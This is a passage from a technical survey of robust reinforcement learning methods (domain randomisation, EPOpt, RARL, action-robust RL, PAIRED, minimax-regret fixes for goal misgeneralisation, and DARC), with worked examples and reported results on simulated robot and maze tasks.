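Here D is the distribution the designer draws from, and P_ξ is the dynamics under settings ξ. Dennis and colleagues cite Nick Jakobi's 1997 work in evolutionary robotics for the idea. A well-known later version, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017), varied images instead of physics. Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network was accurate to 1.5 cm on real images, which was enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter. They reasoned that if the simulator varies enough, the real world may be just one more variation to the model. This is supervised learning with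 heavy data augmentation and no adversary.

The same reasoning applies to physics, but random variation is only part of the method. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually first build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it, so that the random variations around it include the real system. The policy often has memory, which can help it adapt to the settings it encounters.

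An average can also hide a setting in which the policy fails. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, therefore trained on the worst fraction of simulated runs. Their objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the expected return over the worst fraction α of runs:

CVaR_α = E[G | G ≤ Q_α]

where Q_α is the return that a fraction α of runs fail to exceed. Suppose policy A earns 100 on nine floors out of ten and 10 on an icy one, while policy B earns 85 on all ten. A has the better average, 91 against 85. B is better once α falls below 60%, and on the worst tenth of runs it leads by 85 to 10.

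CVaR DRO does the same with training examples instead of simulated runs. In both cases, the adversary can multiply the weight of an existing example or run by at most 1/α, but cannot add new ones. So if the designer never randomises the friction, the worst runs will all have the original friction.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto and colleagues wanted to avoid listing parameters, so they trained a second agent to apply forces to the robot. Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), is a zero-sum game. At each step, the robot's policy π and the adversary's policy ν both observe the state s and act at the same time. The robot moves its joints with action a, and the adversary applies a force w at points that the designer chose, such as the feet. The robot receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r:

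max_π min_ν E_{π,ν} [Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)]

Solving this game exactly takes far too much computation, so the two policies take turns to learn:

1. Give both policies random initial weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the two together and update the robot's policy to raise its reward, for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the robot's policy fixed and update the adversary in the same way to lower that reward.
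4. Return to step 2, until training ends.

The adversary has to keep learning because a robot could overfit to a fixed pattern of pushes. The adversary's maximum force works roughly like α in EPOpt, since a stronger adversary makes the robot train on worse runs.

RARL's formulation comes from H-infinity control. In 2000, Morimoto and Doya built a system in which an actor learned against a disturber, and Pinto and colleagues present RARL as an extension of that system to deep networks. Pinto and colleagues cite adversarial examples only as related work.

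"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compares RARL with TRPO, a standard RL algorithm, by training 50 policies per task with each method from different random seeds. The table shows the average reward of each method's best policy when tested with no adversary and no change to the physics.

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
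| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

RARL's best policy gained 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, but nothing on the other three tasks. Averaged over all 50 seeds, RARL did better on every task except the pendulum, where the methods were similar. Its results on Hopper also varied much less between seeds. Much of the benefit without disturbances therefore seems to come from fewer training runs going wrong, which has little to do with distribution shift.

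The tests with altered physics are more relevant. Pinto and colleagues trained policies with the standard masses and friction coefficients, then changed the mass of the torso (or of the pendulum), the friction, or both. The ordinary policies lost much of their reward when the friction changed, and the RARL policies lost less. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL earned more for most combinations of mass and friction. They left out Swimmer because these changes hardly affect it. The robots had never trained with a different mass or friction, so the results are evidence that a bounded adversary can prepare a policy for changes the adversary never made. But the comparison included neither random pushes nor domain randomisation, so we can't tell whether the robots needed an adversary.

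### When modelling errors act like forces

RARL rests on the claim that errors in a simulator act like extra forces, and for simple mechanics we can check this directly. Suppose the simulated cart has mass m and the real one has mass m′. A motor force u accelerates the real cart by u/m′. To produce the same acceleration in the simulator, the adversary must add

w = u(m/m′ − 1)

If the real cart is twice as heavy as the simulated one, the adversary has to cancel half the motor's force (w = −u/2). If the real cart is half as heavy, the adversary has to add a force equal to the motor's (w = u). An adversary limited to half the motor's maximum force can therefore always imitate a doubled mass, but it can imitate a halved mass only while the motor runs at half its maximum force or less.

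Friction is simpler, because if a 10 kg robot slides on a floor whose friction coefficient is 0.2 higher than in the simulator, the extra drag is about 20 newtons, and an adversary that can apply 20 newtons can reproduce it. One of the adversaries that Pinto and colleagues trained learned to do something similar. When the Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed so as to counteract gravity, which reduced friction. However, an adversary that can apply 20 newtons can also push forwards at one moment and backwards at the next, so it has the same unrealistic freedom as nature in a rectangular uncertainty set.

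Forces cannot always imitate a change in mass exactly. The Hopper's adversary pushed only the foot, but RARL still helped when the tests changed the mass of the torso, so exact imitation does not fully explain the benefit. Perhaps the pushes mainly gave the robot practice in recovering its balance.

In a 2021 workshop paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that shifted the state following each action, much as Sinha and colleagues had done with cart-pole. Each shift was at most e⁻⁵ (about 0.007) long, in states scaled to a standard range. They then tested the agents under changes in friction and robot mass, neither of which the adversary had controlled. The agents earned high returns over a wider range of changes than ordinary agents did on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but not on HalfCheetah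 or Humanoid. The team used the same limit on the shift for every task and could not find one that suited all five.

The best adversaries in this study were simple linear functions of the state and action. Gradient attacks on the agent's value estimates, the closest equivalent to the attacks used to train image classifiers, did worse. Stanton and colleagues suspect that these gradients lead to states where the value estimates are wrong rather than to states that would harm the agent. Image classifiers avoid this problem because their loss can be computed exactly from the label.

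### Disturbing the agent's own actions

An adversary can also interfere with the agent's actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions of this game. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability, say 0.1. In the noisy version, the robot always carries out a weighted sum of the two actions, such as 0.9 times the agent's plus 0.1 times the adversary's. Both definitions limit the adversary's influence.

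In the noisy version, the optimal policy may have to be random. Suppose a robot must steer around a post straight ahead, and its reward is the size of its steering angle, from 0 to 1 on either side. If the robot always steers fully to the right, the adversary steers fully to the left and the reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the robot picks a side at random and the adversary must act without seeing which, the adversary helps as often as it hurts and the average reward is 0.9. In the probabilistic version, the two actions never mix, so the adversary gains nothing from seeing the robot's choice. That version always has a deterministic optimal policy.

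Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) that the noisy version covers only changes in dynamics that a change of action could imitate. For example, it can represent a weak motor, but not a sideways gust of wind on a robot with no sideways motor.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, dispense with the second agent. They learn a value function that assumes the worst bounded change δ to every later action:

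Q_adv(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_{s′} [min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} E_{a′∼π} Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)]

This is a robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with the uncertainty moved from the transitions to the actions. The objective resembles those of control theory and operations research. In deep RL, the search for δ uses a method from supervised learning, projected gradient descent, which is the attack Mądry and colleagues used to train image classifiers.

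### Adversaries that stop the agent learning

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) acknowledges that very large forces make training unstable. Dennis and colleagues demonstrated this on Hopper with an adversary that added torques to the joints. They raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the agent's over the first 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the adversary drove the agent's reward to zero, where it stayed until training ended. The resulting policy also did poorly when the mass and friction changed.

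Training can fail even when neither side is too strong. Kamalaruban and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent chooses a number θ to raise a score and the adversary chooses ω to lower it:

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

The only equilibrium is at (0, 0). The gradients for the two players are ω(2θω − 1) and θ(2θω − 1), so both are also zero wherever θω = ½. If both players start at 0.79 and follow their gradients in small steps, they stop near θ = 1 and ω = ½. For that ω, θ = 1 gives the agent its lowest possible score, but the slope there is zero, so the gradient gives the agent no direction in which to improve.

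To fix this, they add random noise to the updates so that training can drift away from such points. This made adversarial training more robust on simulated robot tasks with altered masses. But noisy updates with no adversary performed comparably to or better than adversarial training with standard updates, so noise alone may provide some of the benefit of an adversary.

Another approach strengthens the adversary only as the agent improves. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) trains on a robust MDP whose uncertainty set is a KL ball of radius ε. Policies were fragile when ε was fixed at a small value, and a large fixed value made policies overcautious or made training unstable. The algorithm estimates how much worst-case return the agent would lose if ε grew slightly, and raises ε more slowly when this loss is larger.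 Average returns under various perturbations were 24.1% higher than with fixed or simpler schedules.

### Charging the adversary for force

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give the adversary a reason to use small forces. It maximises a ratio:

expected total cost to the controller / expected total of squared forces

Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the controller's cost more than quadruples. The ratio resembles the limit Γ² in H-infinity control, but the designer doesn't have to set a penalty on force. It carries no formal guarantee because it is measured against one trained adversary, not the worst possible one.

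They tested the method, CoDRA, on balancing a pole on a cart, with 20 seeds per method. The table shows average costs for a single pole, where lower is better. The adversary's force was at most 2.5 in training, while the test force was a constant 6. The last column shows the worst result over 15 combinations of pole and cart mass.

| Training | No change | Force of 6 | Worst change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
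| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversary replaces actions | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Adversary mixed into actions | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomisation over masses performed best when the masses changed within a range it had trained on, and worst when a force was applied. RARL did about as well as ordinary training. The adversaries that acted through the motors made performance worse even when nothing had changed.

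On a harder task, with a second pole on top of the first and a penalty for falling, an adversary helped much more. During training, the adversary could apply forces of up to 5. Under a constant force of 4, CoDRA's controllers fell in 8% of episodes, compared with 54–100% for the main comparison methods. At 6, beyond the training range, CoDRA lost most of this advantage, with its controllers falling in 78% of episodes and the others in 87–100%. Its average cost at that force was 7.29, against 8.01 for RARL, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

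This study also includes the comparison with random forces that Pinto and colleagues left out. On the double pole, random forces beat RARL at test forces up to 2. CoDRA still did clearly better, with a cost of 0.62 against 2.54 at a force of 2. When the masses changed instead, the average difference between CoDRA and random forces was too small to distinguish from chance. The random forces varied from step to step and largely cancelled out, whereas the test forces were constant. Random forces held constant for a whole episode would have been a fairer comparison.

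Stanton and colleagues ran a similar check with random noise, tuning its size separately. Their linear adversaries gave the most consistent improvement across tasks. Both studies suggest that a well-controlled adversary has some benefit beyond that of random variation, at least on some tasks, but neither supports the assumption that a stronger adversary gives a more robust policy.

### From worst return to worst regret

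Limiting the adversary's force does not help much when it designs whole environments, because an adversary that minimises return can wall off the goal of a maze. Rewarding it for the agent's regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's return, makes an open maze the better choice. If the agent earns 0.3 in an open maze where the best possible return is 1, its regret is 0.7. In the walled maze its regret is 0, because no agent can reach the goal.

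Choosing a policy by its worst-case regret instead of its worst-case return can change which policy is preferred, even when no environment is impossible. Suppose a cautious robot earns a return of 20 on ice and 30 on a dry floor, while a brisk one earns 15 and 100. The cautious robot has the better worst-case return, 20 against 15. But if no other policy does better on either floor, its worst-case regret is 70, on the dry floor, while the brisk robot's is only 5, on ice. Choosing the brisk robot is then sensible unless the 5 points lost on ice represent something the designer cannot accept, such as injuries.

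The best possible return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with another agent, the antagonist. Their algorithm, PAIRED, repeats four steps:

1. The adversary builds an environment, for example by placing the agent, the goal and then the walls of a maze one at a time.
2. The agent and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return.
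4. Update the adversary and the antagonist to raise this difference, and the agent to lower it.

If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the agent cannot. The mazes therefore start simple and become harder as the agent improves. In theory, if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist respond optimally to the agent, the agent has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Training may never reach that equilibrium, and a weak antagonist makes the estimated regret too low.

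On mazes designed by a person, PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with random walls solved neither. Random placement hardly ever produces a long corridor, so domain randomisation had given its agents no practice with one. PAIRED's success rates are low, but its adversary was given no information about labyrinths, so the result is some of the better evidence that an adversary can prepare an agent for an unforeseen environment, provided the adversary could have built that environment. On Hopper, PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable without careful tuning of the adversary's strength, and the agent coped better with changes in mass and friction.

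### Regret and the wrong goal

An agent can also remain fully capable in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this with a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese. In nearly all training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese. The corner acts like a spurious feature in supervised learning, and the rare mazes with cheese elsewhere are like the few photographs of waterbirds on land.

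A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes and returns lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training may well leave this behaviour uncorrected. A regret-maximising adversary would instead present only mazes in which the mouse goes to the corner and misses the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret comes within ε of the best return under any mix of the mazes in the set. The proof is short if the policy can see which maze it is in, because an ideal policy then has zero regret in every maze, which makes the lowest worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore on average over any mix. As with DRO, the guarantee applies only to mazes in the set.

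In experiments, mice trained with domain randomisation learned to seek the corner rather than the cheese unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% of such mazes, and some with even fewer. These methods stored mazes with high estimated regret and replayed them, and one also made random edits to stored mazes. Unlike group DRO, which requires the groups to be specified in advance, they found the informative mazes automatically, though they needed a correct reward in those mazes.

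The methods failed when mazes with the cheese away from the corner were so rare that the adversary seldom or never found one. In the main tests, the editing method could not create new ones. When the researchers allowed it to move the cheese out of the corner, it succeeded even though the original training set had no mazes of this kind.

Poor estimates of regret caused another failure. In a task with keys and chests, the editing method did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated the best possible return in each maze from the highest return achieved there so far. High returns were hard to reach by chance in the informative mazes, so the method underestimated their regret. When the researchers supplied the true best return, computed separately, the method worked at every positive frequency they tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

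### Domain classifiers for a mismatched simulator

A designer who has some data from the real environment can use them to correct for the simulator's errors, as domain adaptation uses unlabelled target images. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, do this by changing the reward. For each simulated transition from s to s′ under action a, they add

Δr = log p_target(s′|s, a) − log p_source(s′|s, a)

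The source is the simulator and the target is the environment of use. A robot might pass through a gap with probability 0.9 in the simulator but 0.01 in reality, where a wall blocks it. The correction is then log(0.01/0.9), or about −4.5, so the robot learns to go around.

Δr can be estimated with two classifiers, without knowing these probabilities. The first predicts whether a transition came from the source or the target from s, a and s′, and the second predicts this from s and a alone. By Bayes' rule, Δr is the first classifier's log-odds of "target" minus the second's. The subtraction matters because the robot may visit some states more often in the simulator even where the dynamics are the same. Performance dropped considerably without the subtraction.

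The method, DARC, runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator, and occasionally in the target environment, and store the transitions.
2. Update both classifiers on the stored data.
3. Add Δr to the rewards of the simulated transitions and update the policy on them.
4. Repeat.

Importance weighting uses the same probability ratio to weight the simulated transitions, but it performed poorly in these experiments. In a domain-adversarial network, the classifier's gradient changes the features so that the two domains look alike, whereas DARC changes the robot's behaviour so that the robot avoids the parts of the simulator that differ from reality. An image classifier cannot be trained to avoid inputs in this way, because its outputs do not affect which images it receives.

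In three tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues trained on intact simulated robots and used robots with a disabled joint as the target. In a fourth, the target environment had an added obstacle. DARC matched or beat RL trained in the target environment on three of the four tasks, with 5 to 10 times less target experience. Continuing to train an ordinary simulator policy in the target worked as well as DARC on two tasks.

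The guarantee requires that the best policy for the target environment also do well in the simulator. These tests suit the method because an intact robot can behave as if one joint were broken. Training on the broken robot and then using the intact one would be much harder, because the simulator would contain no examples of what the joint can do when it works. DARC also has to try out unfinished policies in the target environment, which is a serious drawback if mistakes there are dangerous.
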